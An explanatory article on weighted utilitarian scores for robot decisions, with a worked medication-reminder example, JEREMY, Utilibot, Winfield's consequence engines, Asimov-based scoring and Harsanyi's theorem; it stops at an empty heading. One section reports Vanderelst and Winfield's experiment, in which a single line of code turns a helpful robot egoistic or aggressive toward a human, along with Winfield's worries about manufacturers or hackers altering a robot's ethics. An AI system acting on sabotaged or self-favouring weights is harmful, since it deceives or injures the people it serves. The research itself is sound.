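# Choosing robot actions by a weighted utilitarian score

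## What a weighted utilitarian score is

A weighted utilitarian score is a number that a robot computes for each action it could take. The robot then chooses the action with the highest score. To compute the score, it rates how the action would affect each person on values such as wellbeing or autonomy, multiplies each rating by weights for how much that person and that value count, and adds up the results. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the disagreement about the method concerns where the ratings and weights come from and whether it makes sense to add the ratings at all.

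The method belongs to machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy that tries to build machines able to act ethically on their own. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 48 such machines and classifies them partly by the moral theory behind them. Deontological machines follow rules or duties. A virtue-ethical machine would imitate a person of good character. Consequentialist machines compare the outcomes of actions and pick the best, and a robot with a weighted score is one of these. The philosopher James Moor would call it an explicit ethical agent, because its moral premises are stated in its program. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions whether "machine ethics" is a consistent notion, since weak versions make it too easy for a machine to count as having an ethics and strong versions may describe no existing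 machine. The scoring method doesn't depend on settling this question, because a robot can add up scores whether or not it is morally responsible for anything.

Utilitarianism is the best-known consequentialist theory. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill held that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone it affects. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, a computer scientist and a philosopher who programmed an early medication-reminding robot, argue that this doctrine at least shows that a plausible ethical theory can be computed, but that most ethicists think it leaves something out. It has trouble with justice, for example, because it can recommend sacrificing one person to the interests of the majority.

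A weighted score keeps the adding and maximising of Bentham and Mill's utilitarianism, but it can give separate points to autonomy and dignity, which they would count only so far as they bring pleasure. It can also count one person for more than another, while Bentham and Mill would count everyone's pleasure equally. Robots that use related methods already exist, at least in simulation. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes a service robot that decides whom to serve by adding up the ranks that users give to considerations such as old age or urgency.

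### A missed dose

Suppose a care robot reminds an older woman to take her medicine. She acknowledges the reminder but does not take the dose, and the robot detects this. It can Report this to a care worker, Remind her again, or Log the missed dose and do nothing more. This dilemma has a long history in machine ethics. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, simulated a version with almost the same three options and traced it through the Andersons' work to the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. They also noticed that a robot that keeps choosing to remind is, in effect, only logging.

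*MedEthEx* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) presented a prototype adviser on medical ethics, and the Andersons later programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to handle a medication dilemma. Nao balanced the duties to secure the benefit of the medicine, to prevent the harm of missing it, and to respect the autonomy of the patient, whom they assumed to be a competent adult. A learning algorithm derived the principle for balancing these duties from cases that people had already judged, so nobody entered weights by hand. Under this principle, the robot challenged the patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare.

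The views of people outside the field do not settle the matter either. In *Ethics 4.0*, Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023) gave 524 people short stories about a human or robot carer whose patient refuses medication. Participants found it more acceptable to respect the refusal and thought the carer who did so was warmer, but they rated the carer who put the patient's health first as more competent and more trustworthy. Robots that help with medication are already in use. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) describes ElliQ, a talking tabletop companion for older people living alone, which keeps track of medications and can notify a caregiver when its user feels unwell. Washington State's Medicaid programme began paying for it in 2026.

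### Wellbeing, autonomy, safety and dignity

Four values matter in the medication example, and researchers do not define any of them in quite the same way.

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, showed people in a nursing home cards that defined wellbeing as good physical and mental health. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025), which draws on a review of 43 publications and consultation with ethicists, uses the word only for mental welfare and puts physical welfare under safety. One existing measure is the quality-adjusted life year, which multiplies time lived by a number for the quality of health during that time. This is a coarse way to measure the effect of one tablet, and Ramanayake and Nallur built a finer one. They graded medicines from 1 (a painkiller) through 2 (blood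 pressure tablets) to 3 (insulin), counted the doses missed in a row, and lowered the estimated wellbeing as either number rose.

Autonomy is a person's ability to make her own decisions and act on them. Abbo and colleagues narrow it to freedom of thought from outside influence and use "agency" for physical freedom. On their definition, persuasion and nudging threaten autonomy, so a second reminder threatens it even though the woman may ignore it. Ramanayake and Nallur's robot scores 1 for autonomy when it obeys an instruction and 0.5 when it only records the incident. It loses 0.1 for each follow-up so far, scores −0.7 if it reports her, and would score −1 if it physically restrained her.

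Safety means protection from danger. Zhong and Schmiedel separate physical safety from psychological safety, which is freedom from harms such as stress and discomfort. The people they interviewed worried most about residents falling. A designer could estimate physical safety from the probability and severity of injury, and psychological safety by asking residents how secure they feel. In the medication example, the danger comes from not taking the medicine.

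Abbo and colleagues use dignity to cover both the respect owed to every human being and a person's own self-image. Deceiving someone violates it, as does treating them in a way they find degrading. Dignity is probably the hardest of the four to measure. In *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) asked 22 care workers and 25 medical staff to rate whether a robot that films an older man to detect falls undermines his dignity. The care workers gave filming an average of 5.23 and the medical staff 3.96, with lower scores meaning a greater threat. These ratings came from staff, not from the man being filmed. It can even be unclear whether an action should raise or lower the dignity score. *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use* argues that a robot can be ethically preferable to a human helper for washing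 and similar private tasks, while *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults* notes that many users are reluctant to hand emotionally sensitive care over to autonomous machines.

These values can conflict in ordinary care. Zhong and Schmiedel's participants agreed that a resident who refuses therapy should make the final decision, though everyone except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate her first. Caregivers worried about accidents when residents walk back to their rooms alone, and one caregiver put safety first. A fall may be much worse than a missed therapy session, so the same weights, applied to different scores, could produce both answers.

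### The formula and the worked example

The score of an action is

$$S(a) = \sum_i w_i \sum_k v_k \, u_{ik}(a)$$

where:

- $a$ is an action, here Report, Remind or Log;
- $i$ runs over the stakeholders, the people whose interests the score takes into account;
- $k$ runs over the values: wellbeing, autonomy, safety and dignity;
- $u_{ik}(a)$ is the score of action $a$ for stakeholder $i$ on value $k$, here out of 10;
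- $v_k$ is the value weight, which says how much a point on one value counts against a point on another;
- $w_i$ is the stakeholder weight, which says how much one person's total counts against another's;
- $\sum$ means "add up", and $S(a)$ is the result.

For each action $a$, the robot first adds up each person's scores across the values, then combines these totals across people to get $S(a)$. It takes the action with the largest $S(a)$.

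The medication example has two stakeholders, the resident and her daughter. The resident has a score for each of the four values. The daughter has only one, for her own wellbeing, which suffers if her mother goes without treatment. All these numbers are invented.

| | Report | Remind | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident: wellbeing | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Resident: autonomy | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Resident: safety | 9 | 6 | 3 |
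| Resident: dignity | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Resident's total, equal value weights | 5.5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Daughter: wellbeing | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Final score, stakeholder weights 0.8 and 0.2 | **6.2** | 5.8 | 5.0 |

With equal value weights of 0.25, the resident's total for Report is (8 + 2 + 9 + 3) ÷ 4 = 5.5. Her totals favour Remind, but only half a point separates her best action from her worst, while the daughter's scores range over seven points. With a stakeholder weight of 0.8 for the resident and 0.2 for the daughter, Report comes to 0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.2, Remind to 5.8 and Log to 5.0. The robot therefore chooses Report, because the daughter's scores outweigh the resident's slight preference for Remind even at a fifth of the total weight.

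The calculation assumes that each person's value weights add up to 1. The daughter has only one value, wellbeing, so it gets a weight of 1, while her mother's wellbeing gets 0.25. Strictly, $v$ should therefore be indexed by $i$ as well as $k$. If a programmer gave the daughter's wellbeing a weight of 0.25 too, the scores would be 4.85, 5.05 and 4.7, and the robot would choose to remind.

The list of values matters in a similar way. The resident's wellbeing and safety scores are nearly identical, because both depend mostly on whether she takes the medicine. If a designer averaged them into one value called health and weighted health, autonomy and dignity equally, the final scores would be 5.4 for Report, 5.8 for Remind and 5.73 for Log. The robot would again choose Remind, even though nobody's view of the resident or her daughter had changed.

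### Predictions, scores and weights

The final number combines a prediction of what will happen if the robot acts, a score for how good that would be for someone on a given value, and a weight that sets how much the score counts. People often argue about one of these inputs while thinking they are arguing about another.

Each $u_{ik}(a)$ depends on predictions about what the action will lead to. After a reminder, the resident may or may not take her medicine. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) handles this uncertainty in the standard way, with expected utility, which multiplies the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. If a taken dose is worth 9 for the resident's wellbeing, a missed dose is worth 3, and a second reminder has an even chance of working, then Remind scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 3 = 6, the figure in the table. If second reminders had worked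 four times out of five in the robot's records, the score would rise to 7.8 because of the new prediction, with the worth of each outcome unchanged.

Predictions, wellbeing scores and weights each need a different kind of support. Anyone can check a prediction by counting how often the resident takes her medicine after a second reminder. A wellbeing score requires medical knowledge and, where possible, the resident's own account of how she feels. Observation cannot establish that her daughter's wellbeing should have a weight of 0.2.

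In practice, scores and predictions are hard to separate. The physician who sets up the Andersons' robot enters both a score for the greatest harm that a missed dose could do and a prediction of how long that harm would take to occur. Autonomy scores are even harder to separate from predictions because they can depend on what the resident intended. Ramanayake and Nallur give their robot a positive autonomy score for merely recording a missed dose because they assume that the resident meant to miss it. The 9 for Log in the table depends on the same assumption. If she acknowledged the reminder, went to get a glass of water and forgot, then logging doesn't respect any decision of hers and the 9 is far too high. Two nurses who disagree about the 9 may value autonomy equally and disagree only about whether she meant to miss the dose.

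A system can also weight values without anyone having written the weights down. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten vision-language models on synthetic household scenes in which values conflict. These models are AI systems that take in images and text, and roboticists use them as planners. The ten models tended to favour safety over privacy. When told to prioritise a value that went against their usual preference, they chose the wrong action 80% of the time on average. With a weighted score, the priorities are at least written down, so a resident or a nurse could read them and object.

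### What people disagree about

Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that adding up the numbers may be inappropriate even if every consequence has one. The worked example adds a mother's points to her daughter's, which assumes that a point means the same for both. Some philosophers and economists doubt that anyone can make such interpersonal comparisons. Others accept the comparison but ask who may set the weights, whether engineers, clinicians, or the people who live with the robot. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a systematic review, lists whose interests should come first among its open questions. The answer matters more if a small change in a weight would change the robot's action. The weight at which the action changes is the switching point.

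A deeper objection is that some values should never be traded for others, however large the gain. On this view, a competent adult's refusal is a constraint, a rule that excludes an action whatever its score. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) goes further and argues that in some situations no assignment of utilities gives the right answer. Its example is a medical robot low on power, which can resuscitate one patient now or recharge and resuscitate others later. The paper argues that at least some ethicists would want the robot to save the patient in front of it.

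The Andersons think machines should not decide autonomously where ethicists disagree about what is permissible. Tolmeijer and colleagues respond to that position by arguing that declining to act is itself a choice with moral weight. In the medication example, Log is the closest option to declining, and it leaves the medicine untaken.

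## The engineering case: robots that predict and score consequences

Engineers who build such robots usually argue that computers are good at predicting consequences, because a robot can simulate an action without carrying it out. The roboticist Alan Winfield argues in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* that this makes a consequentialist robot practical to build, whereas it is much harder to see how to build one with an ethics of duty or virtue. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) add in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* that many cultures share a conception of morality in which consequences count, so consequentialism is a reasonable place to start.

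A computer also adds exactly. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, argue that a program can do Bentham's arithmetic strictly where a person would only estimate, that it can be impartial, and that it can consider every possible action. They conclude that machines can follow Bentham's theory at least as well as people, given the same data. This claim is about the arithmetic, so it doesn't rule out errors in the data. If someone enters a biased estimate of how much the resident will mind, the total will be biased too.

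Finally, engineers can inspect a score. Vanderelst and Winfield put the scoring in a separate "Ethical Layer", which checks each proposed behaviour before the robot executes it, so engineers can examine the layer without examining the whole controller. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, agree that people need to understand such decisions. A driver may accept a strange route from a satnav, but few people would accept an unexplained violation of their privacy. However, Dennis and Fisher think that optimising over several objectives makes a robot harder to inspect and verify, and they prefer explicit rules. A nurse could read every term in the medication example, but probably not in a sum with hundreds of terms.

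A common objection is that nobody can calculate all the consequences of every action for everyone affected. Cloos (2005), in *The Utilibot Project*, replies that most utilitarians use their theory as a standard for what makes an action right and don't require anyone to calculate with it directly. A robot can therefore use a separate procedure, such as expected utility, to look for actions likely to meet the standard. This answers the objection, but the quality of the robot's choices still depends on how accurate its predictions are.

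### Pleasure on a five-point scale

JEREMY is a program that advises a human user. For each action, the user names the people it would affect and chooses how pleasant or unpleasant it would be for each of them and how likely that is. The program then calculates

$$J(a) = \sum_i p_i(a)\, l_i(a)$$

where $p_i(a)$ is 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable, and $l_i(a)$ is 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, for very likely, somewhat likely or not very likely. Pleasure is the only value, and everyone has the same stakeholder weight.

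Suppose a care worker used JEREMY for the medication example and entered these invented estimates:

| | Resident | Daughter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | −2 × 0.5 = −1.0 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | **0.6** |
| Remind | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 |
| Log | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | −2 × 0.5 = −1.0 | −0.2 |

JEREMY would recommend Report. But if the care worker changed one menu choice, rating the resident "very likely" instead of "somewhat likely" to hate being reported, the resident's score for Report would fall to −1.6 and the total to 0. Report would then tie with Remind, and JEREMY would present both as equally right.

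The form also allows only one level of pleasure and one likelihood per person for each action. A second reminder might work or fail, and these outcomes would affect the resident differently, so the care worker has to combine them into one estimate.

JEREMY also has the same problem with justice as Bentham's theory, which Anderson and colleagues illustrate with the example of killing one person to save five. On JEREMY's scale, a very likely and very bad outcome for one person counts −1.6, and a very likely and very good outcome for each of five people counts 8 in total, so the killing scores 6.4. They later replaced the sum with rules learned from ethicists' judgements, but kept a graded scale for how far an action satisfies or violates each duty.

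### A robot that monitors one person's health

Cloos's Utilibot is a design for a home robot that would mop floors, make tea and clean worktops while watching for medical emergencies. Its user would wear a sensor that transmits her heart signal, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen. The robot would interpret these readings with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a variable, such as high blood pressure or stroke, and arrows run from causes to effects. A table at each node gives the probability of each of its values, given the values of its causes.

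When the robot observes something new, such as numbness or an abnormal heart trace, it updates the probability of a stroke. Cloos makes the network dynamic by linking copies of it for successive moments, so current readings also give probabilities for what will happen next. A second network does the same for hazards in the home, such as wet floors and carbon monoxide.

To choose actions, Utilibot would use a Markov decision process, a model of decisions in which each action affects the situations that follow. It has a set of states, a probability $T(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward $R(s)$ for being in each state. The next state depends only on the current state and the action. In the standard formulation, the long-run value of a state is

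$$U(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, U(s')$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Solving this equation for every state gives a policy, which tells the robot what to do in each state it might enter. This suits a task like mopping, because the danger comes afterwards, when someone walks across the wet floor. Cloos wants the robot to mop when its user is least likely to come through, and to ask her about her plans if it can't tell.

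The utilities run from −1000 for death to +1000 for optimal vital signs. Cloos thinks this avoids arbitrariness, because human physiology determines which readings are healthy and which are fatal. But physiology settles only the ends of the scale, not the values between them. Cloos suggests −800 for a temperature of 104°F. A robot that maximises expected utility would then be indifferent between a guaranteed 104°F fever and a gamble no doctor would accept, with a 90% chance of death and a 10% chance of perfect health, since 0.9 × (−1000) + 0.1 × 1000 = −800.

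The predictions need checking too. In an emergency, Utilibot would call for help and give its user oxygen and an aspirin. Cloos describes these actions as non-threatening, but bleeding causes some strokes, and aspirin can make those worse.

Cloos starts with one user because the robot needs a separate profile for each person it monitors. The user fills in a detailed medical questionnaire, and the robot records her normal vital signs and adjusts its estimates of her risks as it observes her. The second version would add pleasure and pain, and only the third would use tools from game theory to consider another person. Starting with one user also postpones the problem of comparing one person's wellbeing with another's, but the choice of values is just as important. If the robot in the medication example ignored the resident's autonomy and considered only her wellbeing and safety, with equal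 weights, Report would score 8.5, Remind 6 and Log 3, so the robot would report her.

### Rescuing a robot from a hole

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a consequence engine and tested it on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. One e-puck, A, had to cross a 220 by 180 cm arena to reach a goal while avoiding a virtual hole. Another, H, stood in for a human and could not detect the hole. A could save H by driving towards H, which would then turn away to avoid a collision.

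Every half second, A's consequence engine simulated about 30 possible actions, looking ten seconds ahead for both robots. Winfield and colleagues explain the idea with a simplified case in which each outcome has a danger score, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal:

| A's action | Danger to A | Danger to the human | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | **8** |
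| Stand still | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The final column is not from the paper, which gives an if-then rule instead. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action least dangerous for the human. This rule selects "ahead right", where the robot bumps into the human before she reaches the hole. The unweighted sum selects the same action, but if danger to the robot counted more than 1.5 times as much as danger to the human, the robot would let her fall.

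The robots themselves ran on a sum. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, list the four terms that the 2014 system weighted and added for each action:

- how close it would bring A to its goal;
- whether it would put A in danger;
- whether one of the "humans" would be in danger;
- how close it would bring A to the "humans".

A took the action with the highest score. The 2014 paper describes the score as a sum of potential functions, which assign a number to each point on the floor. One drew A towards its goal. A stronger one drew A towards a robot in danger and was zero when none was.

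Dennis and colleagues report that the weights let danger to a human veto an action. A weighted sum can do this if the weight is large enough. For example, if the other terms combined could never differ by more than 10 points between two actions, a penalty of 11 for endangering a human would always make an action that endangers someone score lower than one that doesn't. The 2014 paper does not print the weights, so readers can't check this from the paper alone. Dennis and colleagues' version replaced the sum with an order of precedence, which they could verify formally.

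In the trials with one robot standing in for a human, robot A rescued it every time. Winfield and colleagues then added a second stand-in, H2, and started both at the same distance from the hole. Over 33 runs, A rescued at least one of them in about 19 (58%), including both in about 3 (9%), and rescued neither in about 14.

When the two were in equal danger, the engine favoured neither, and A sometimes tried to reach both and arrived too late for either. Small differences in starting position and timing broke the tie in many of the successful runs. Winfield and colleagues could have added a tie-breaking rule but chose not to, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds.

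A also failed because it scored its next move afresh every half second and kept no record of what it had started. The tie doesn't fully explain the failures, because if H and H2 count equally, saving either is better than saving neither, and a coin toss would have been enough to choose. In *Ethics for Autonomous Robots* (2015), the same researchers, Winfield, Blum and Liu, blame this lack of memory, but they think that always sticking to the first choice would be "just as bad". A robot that did so might ignore a chance to save the second human after the first was safe. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes evaluating whole sequences of behaviour instead, with a running total of how far the robot has departed from acceptable conduct, which it calls "mechanical guilt".

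The harm from a hole in the floor is also unusually easy to predict. Dennis and Fisher point out that simulation can't establish risks to free will and autonomy in the same way, and probably can't establish risks to privacy within a family. They suggest that a robot may need to ask the person involved. If someone smokes at home, the robot could check that she knows the dangers and then leave her alone. Before scoring Log for autonomy in the medication example, the robot could ask the resident whether she meant to skip the dose.

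### Asimov's laws as scores

The designs of several of these robots draw on Isaac Asimov's fiction. Under his three laws, a robot may not injure a human or allow one to come to harm, must obey orders unless this conflicts with the first law, and must protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two. Gips, in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, called them "laws for slaves" and wanted robots to behave more like ethical people.

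*Application of soar cognitive agent based on utilitarian ethics theory* (Van Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2017) applies Asimov's laws to a home service robot. As Tolmeijer and colleagues describe it, the robot has information about the family members. When it receives a request, it gives each possible response a utility under each law and chooses the response with the highest total. It can obey, refuse, or partly obey by proposing an alternative. *Application of modified Asimov's laws to the agent of home service robot* (Van Dang, Jun and colleagues, 2018) applies modified laws to a robot that delivers food, with particular attention to the health of elderly and sick people.

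Asimov's laws rank avoiding harm above obedience, so no amount of obedience justifies harm. Adding utilities can break this ranking. Suppose a resident with diabetes asks a robot for cake. The robot's designer scores serving it −1 for harm and +3 for obedience, offering fruit 0 and +1, and refusing 0 and −3. The totals are 2, 1 and −3, so the robot serves the cake. If the designer changes the harm score for serving cake to −5, its total falls to −2 and the robot offers fruit. The robot follows Asimov's ranking only if the designer makes the penalty for harm large enough to outweigh the gain from obedience.

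Vanderelst and Winfield's 2017 system protects the order with a threshold. They used two Naos, one of which stood in for a human, and calculated how safe each would be from its distance to a dangerous place:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(d - t)}}$$

Here $d$ is the predicted final distance in metres, $\beta$ is 10 and $t$ is 0.25. This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from near 0 to near 1. The score is about 0.08 at the dangerous place, 0.5 at 25 cm away and 0.92 at half a metre, and moving further beyond that makes little difference.

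If the human's safety score is above 0.75, which corresponds to about 36 cm, the robot adds its own safety to a term for obedience. At 0.75 or below, it considers only the human's safety. In four experiments, the robot followed the order of priority in Asimov's laws. It avoided danger when left to itself, walked into danger when ordered to, approached danger to block the human's path, and delayed obeying an order until it had stopped the human.

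Vanderelst and Winfield say that they chose the values of $\beta$ and $t$ arbitrarily and that other values gave similar results. That is reassuring for a test with one danger and a few possible positions, but it doesn't show that a care robot's choices would be equally stable, because the scores for its possible actions may be much closer together.

### Changing one line of code

In a later experiment, the same approach produced a robot that harms people. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) imagine a woman playing a shell game against a swindler, with a robot assistant that can see where the ball is. They built a version with two Nao robots and two floor positions that served as buttons, one correct and one incorrect. Only the assistant had information about which was correct. The Nao playing the human walked towards one of the buttons, and about once a second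 the assistant evaluated five actions: going to either button, pointing to either button, or doing nothing.

For each action, the assistant predicted where both Naos would end up, assuming that the human would go wherever it pointed. It then used the same sigmoid, with $d$ now the distance from the incorrect button, to calculate a score $q_h$ for the human and $q_e$ for itself. One line of code turned these into the final score $q$. If the highest and lowest values of $q$ differed by more than 0.2, the assistant took the action with the highest score.

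| Robot | Final score | If the human heads for the incorrect button | If the human heads for the correct button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | $q = q_h$ | Points to the correct one | Does nothing |
| Egoistic | $q = q_e$ | Goes to the correct one itself | Goes to the correct one itself |
| Aggressive | $q = -q_h$ | Does nothing | Points to the incorrect one |

The aggressive robot gained nothing from its behaviour. If the human was about to win, pointing to the incorrect button would lower $q_h$ from nearly 1 to about 0.08, and the minus sign gave that action the highest score. The rest of the program, including the predictions, stayed the same.

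Written as a weighted score, the line sets the stakeholder weights. The ethical robot gives the human a weight of 1 and itself 0, the egoistic robot reverses these weights, and the aggressive robot gives the human −1. Better predictions would make all three robots more effective, including the aggressive one, so the accuracy of a robot's predictions doesn't determine whether it acts in the human's interest.

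Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering can't prevent unethical robots and that legislation must do so. In 2016 Winfield thought the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, but by 2018 he was no longer sure. His Robohub article *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) describes three risks. A manufacturer might secretly program a robot to exploit its users, a user or technician might choose harmful settings, or hackers might change the ethical rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars. He thinks hacking is the most serious. Encryption would help, as would a robot that checks its rules against a secure server and runs without them if the check fails, but he doubts that either would stop a determined attacker.

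Part of this argument applies to robots without any explicit ethics. A car that predicts where pedestrians will walk to avoid them already has the information it would need to hit them. Winfield accepts that hackers can attack ordinary cars too, but he thinks explicit ethics makes their job easier because it concentrates the robot's behaviour in a few rules. That concentration also makes the robot easy to inspect. An auditor who knows where the weights are, and is allowed to see them, can notice a minus sign more easily than a change buried in a large controller.

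Tolmeijer and colleagues argue for accepting some risk, because keeping autonomous machines off the road means giving up benefits such as fewer traffic accidents. But this is mainly an argument for driverless cars. It doesn't show that the cars need an ethical score, which Winfield came to doubt.

His remedy for harmful settings is to fix the ethics in the code, so that neither users nor technicians can adjust them. Reichert and colleagues take the opposite approach with their 2026 service robot, which is mainly meant to give users explicit control over its ethics. They concede that designers may unknowingly build in their own beliefs when they choose which considerations users can rank. Fixing the weights in the code would leave this problem in place and prevent users from correcting it. The case for letting users adjust the settings seems stronger for a care robot in one person's home,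 where a wrong setting affects few people, than for a fleet of cars.

### Sums and language models

Tolmeijer and colleagues classify 9 of the 49 papers in their 2020 survey as purely consequentialist, including those on JEREMY, Utilibot, Van Dang's robot and the consequence engines. Some programs outside this group also add up scores. The survey lists W.D., another program by the Andersons and Armen, under duty-based ethics, although it chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of satisfied duties. In all, 16 of the 49 papers use optimisation, sometimes alongside rules or learning. In optimisation, a formula gives each action a value and the machine takes the action with the best value.

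Of the 2026 systems, Reichert and colleagues' robot still has an explicit utility function, but robots that plan with language models can choose an action without one. Han and colleagues came close to scoring options for each stakeholder when they built their household scenes. For each of 59,612 candidate actions, a language model wrote a first-person reaction for each person affected and labelled it as support, opposition, mixed or neutral. But Han and colleagues used these reactions to identify the value behind each action and did not add them up, and the models they tested simply picked an action.

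Researchers can still estimate what such a model prioritises by observing its choices. Han and colleagues treated each choice as a set of contests in which the value behind the chosen action beat the values behind the rejected ones, and calculated each value's strength from the results. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) applies a similar idea to people. In one of its scenarios, a companion robot has time to give one ten-minute therapy session, either to an autistic child of 10 or to a grandparent of 70 with dementia. In another, a robot must choose between treating a chief executive and a homeless patient. In each scenario, the stakes are equal for both people, so a weighted score with equal stakeholder weights would produce a tie, as it did with the two e-pucks. A model that consistently favours one person is in effect implicitly giving them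 a higher weight.

A designer could also ask a language model for the scores and use ordinary code to add them up. This might supply the autonomy and dignity scores that simulation can't, but the model may rate too generously. When Han and colleagues asked a model to rate the quality of their material on a five-point scale, it gave 4 or more in over 85% of cases, and they switched to yes-or-no questions. If a model rated Report, Remind and Log this generously for autonomy, the three scores would be nearly the same, and autonomy would hardly affect the robot's choice, whatever its weight.

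## The philosophical case for adding up wellbeing

A robot's ability to add up scores doesn't show that adding is the right way to combine them. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham told readers to sum an act's good and bad effects over everyone it affects, but never argued for summing in particular.

In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi argued for adding up wellbeing. Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*, count three defences of utilitarianism in his work. Two bear directly on weighted scores: a theorem about rational choice under risk, published in 1955, and a thought experiment about someone who must choose without knowing which person they will turn out to be.

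### Measuring utility with gambles

Harsanyi's theorem uses von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s. It measures how much a person wants an outcome by the gambles she would accept to get it. This requires that she can rank any two gambles and that her rankings are consistent. If she ranks Q between P and R, there must also be some gamble with P and R as its possible outcomes that is exactly as good to her as Q. Finally, if she is indifferent between two gambles, she must stay indifferent when each is combined with the same chance of a third.

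If her preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function $u$ such that she likes gamble $L$ at least as much as gamble $M$ exactly when

$$\sum_x L(x)\,u(x) \ge \sum_x M(x)\,u(x)$$

where $L(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$ under $L$. As *Measure of Morality* (2025) states in its version of the theorem, this function is unique up to a positive affine transformation. This means that anyone can multiply all her utilities by a positive number, or add a constant to them, and they will still describe the same preferences. Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures in a similar way.

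If the scores in the medication example are utilities, they imply preferences between gambles. The resident's totals are 5.5 for Report, 6 for Remind and 5.75 for Log. Since 5.75 is halfway between the other two, she would have to be indifferent between Log for certain and a coin toss between Remind and Report. Her daughter's scores are 9 for Report, 5 for Remind and 2 for Log, so she would have to be indifferent between Remind for certain and a gamble with a 3/7 chance of Report and a 4/7 chance of Log. A designer could ask them both whether they are indifferent between these options.

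### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy expected utility theory.
- The collective ranking, which here is the robot's, satisfies it too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the collective is indifferent as well. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

It follows that the collective utility is

$$U = \sum_i w_i u_i + c$$

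*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) applies the theorem in machine learning and stresses that the collective value depends only on the individual values. The constant $c$ is the same for every action, so it never affects which action is chosen.

The proof is easiest to follow with two people. Let $x$ be the resident's expected utility from a gamble and $y$ her daughter's. If two gambles give the same $x$ and the same $y$, both women are indifferent between them, so the robot must be too. The robot's utility therefore depends only on $x$ and $y$, so we can write it as $W(x, y)$.

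Now suppose the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between two gambles. Each woman's expected utility is the average of her expected utilities from the two gambles. The robot also satisfies expected utility theory, so its utility is the average of its utilities for the two gambles. $W$ at the midpoint between two pairs is therefore the average of $W$ at those pairs. The same reasoning works for coins with any bias, so $W$ must have the linear form $W(x, y) = w_1 x + w_2 y + c$.

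A rule that favours equality can override a preference that everyone shares. Suppose the robot can give each of two women a utility of 4 for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. Each expects 5 from the toss, so both prefer it. A robot that scores every outcome by the utility of the worse-off person gives both results of the toss a 0 and chooses the certain 4, against both women's wishes. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses this kind of conflict to argue against giving a powerful AI a separate term for equality. An egalitarian can reply that one woman will end up with nothing, and that her earlier willingness to gamble doesn't make this good. Greaves accepts that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject Harsanyi's use of unanimity.

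*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a rule that violates the Pareto principle only slightly is still close to a weighted sum. This helps engineers, whose robots will satisfy conditions like this one only approximately.

However, the theorem supports only the outer sum in the robot's formula, which adds across people. It doesn't show that the resident's own utility is a sum of points for wellbeing, autonomy, safety and dignity. To extend the proof, a designer would have to treat each value as a separate ranking of gambles and assume that the resident is indifferent between two gambles whenever all four rankings place them equal.

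### The missing weights

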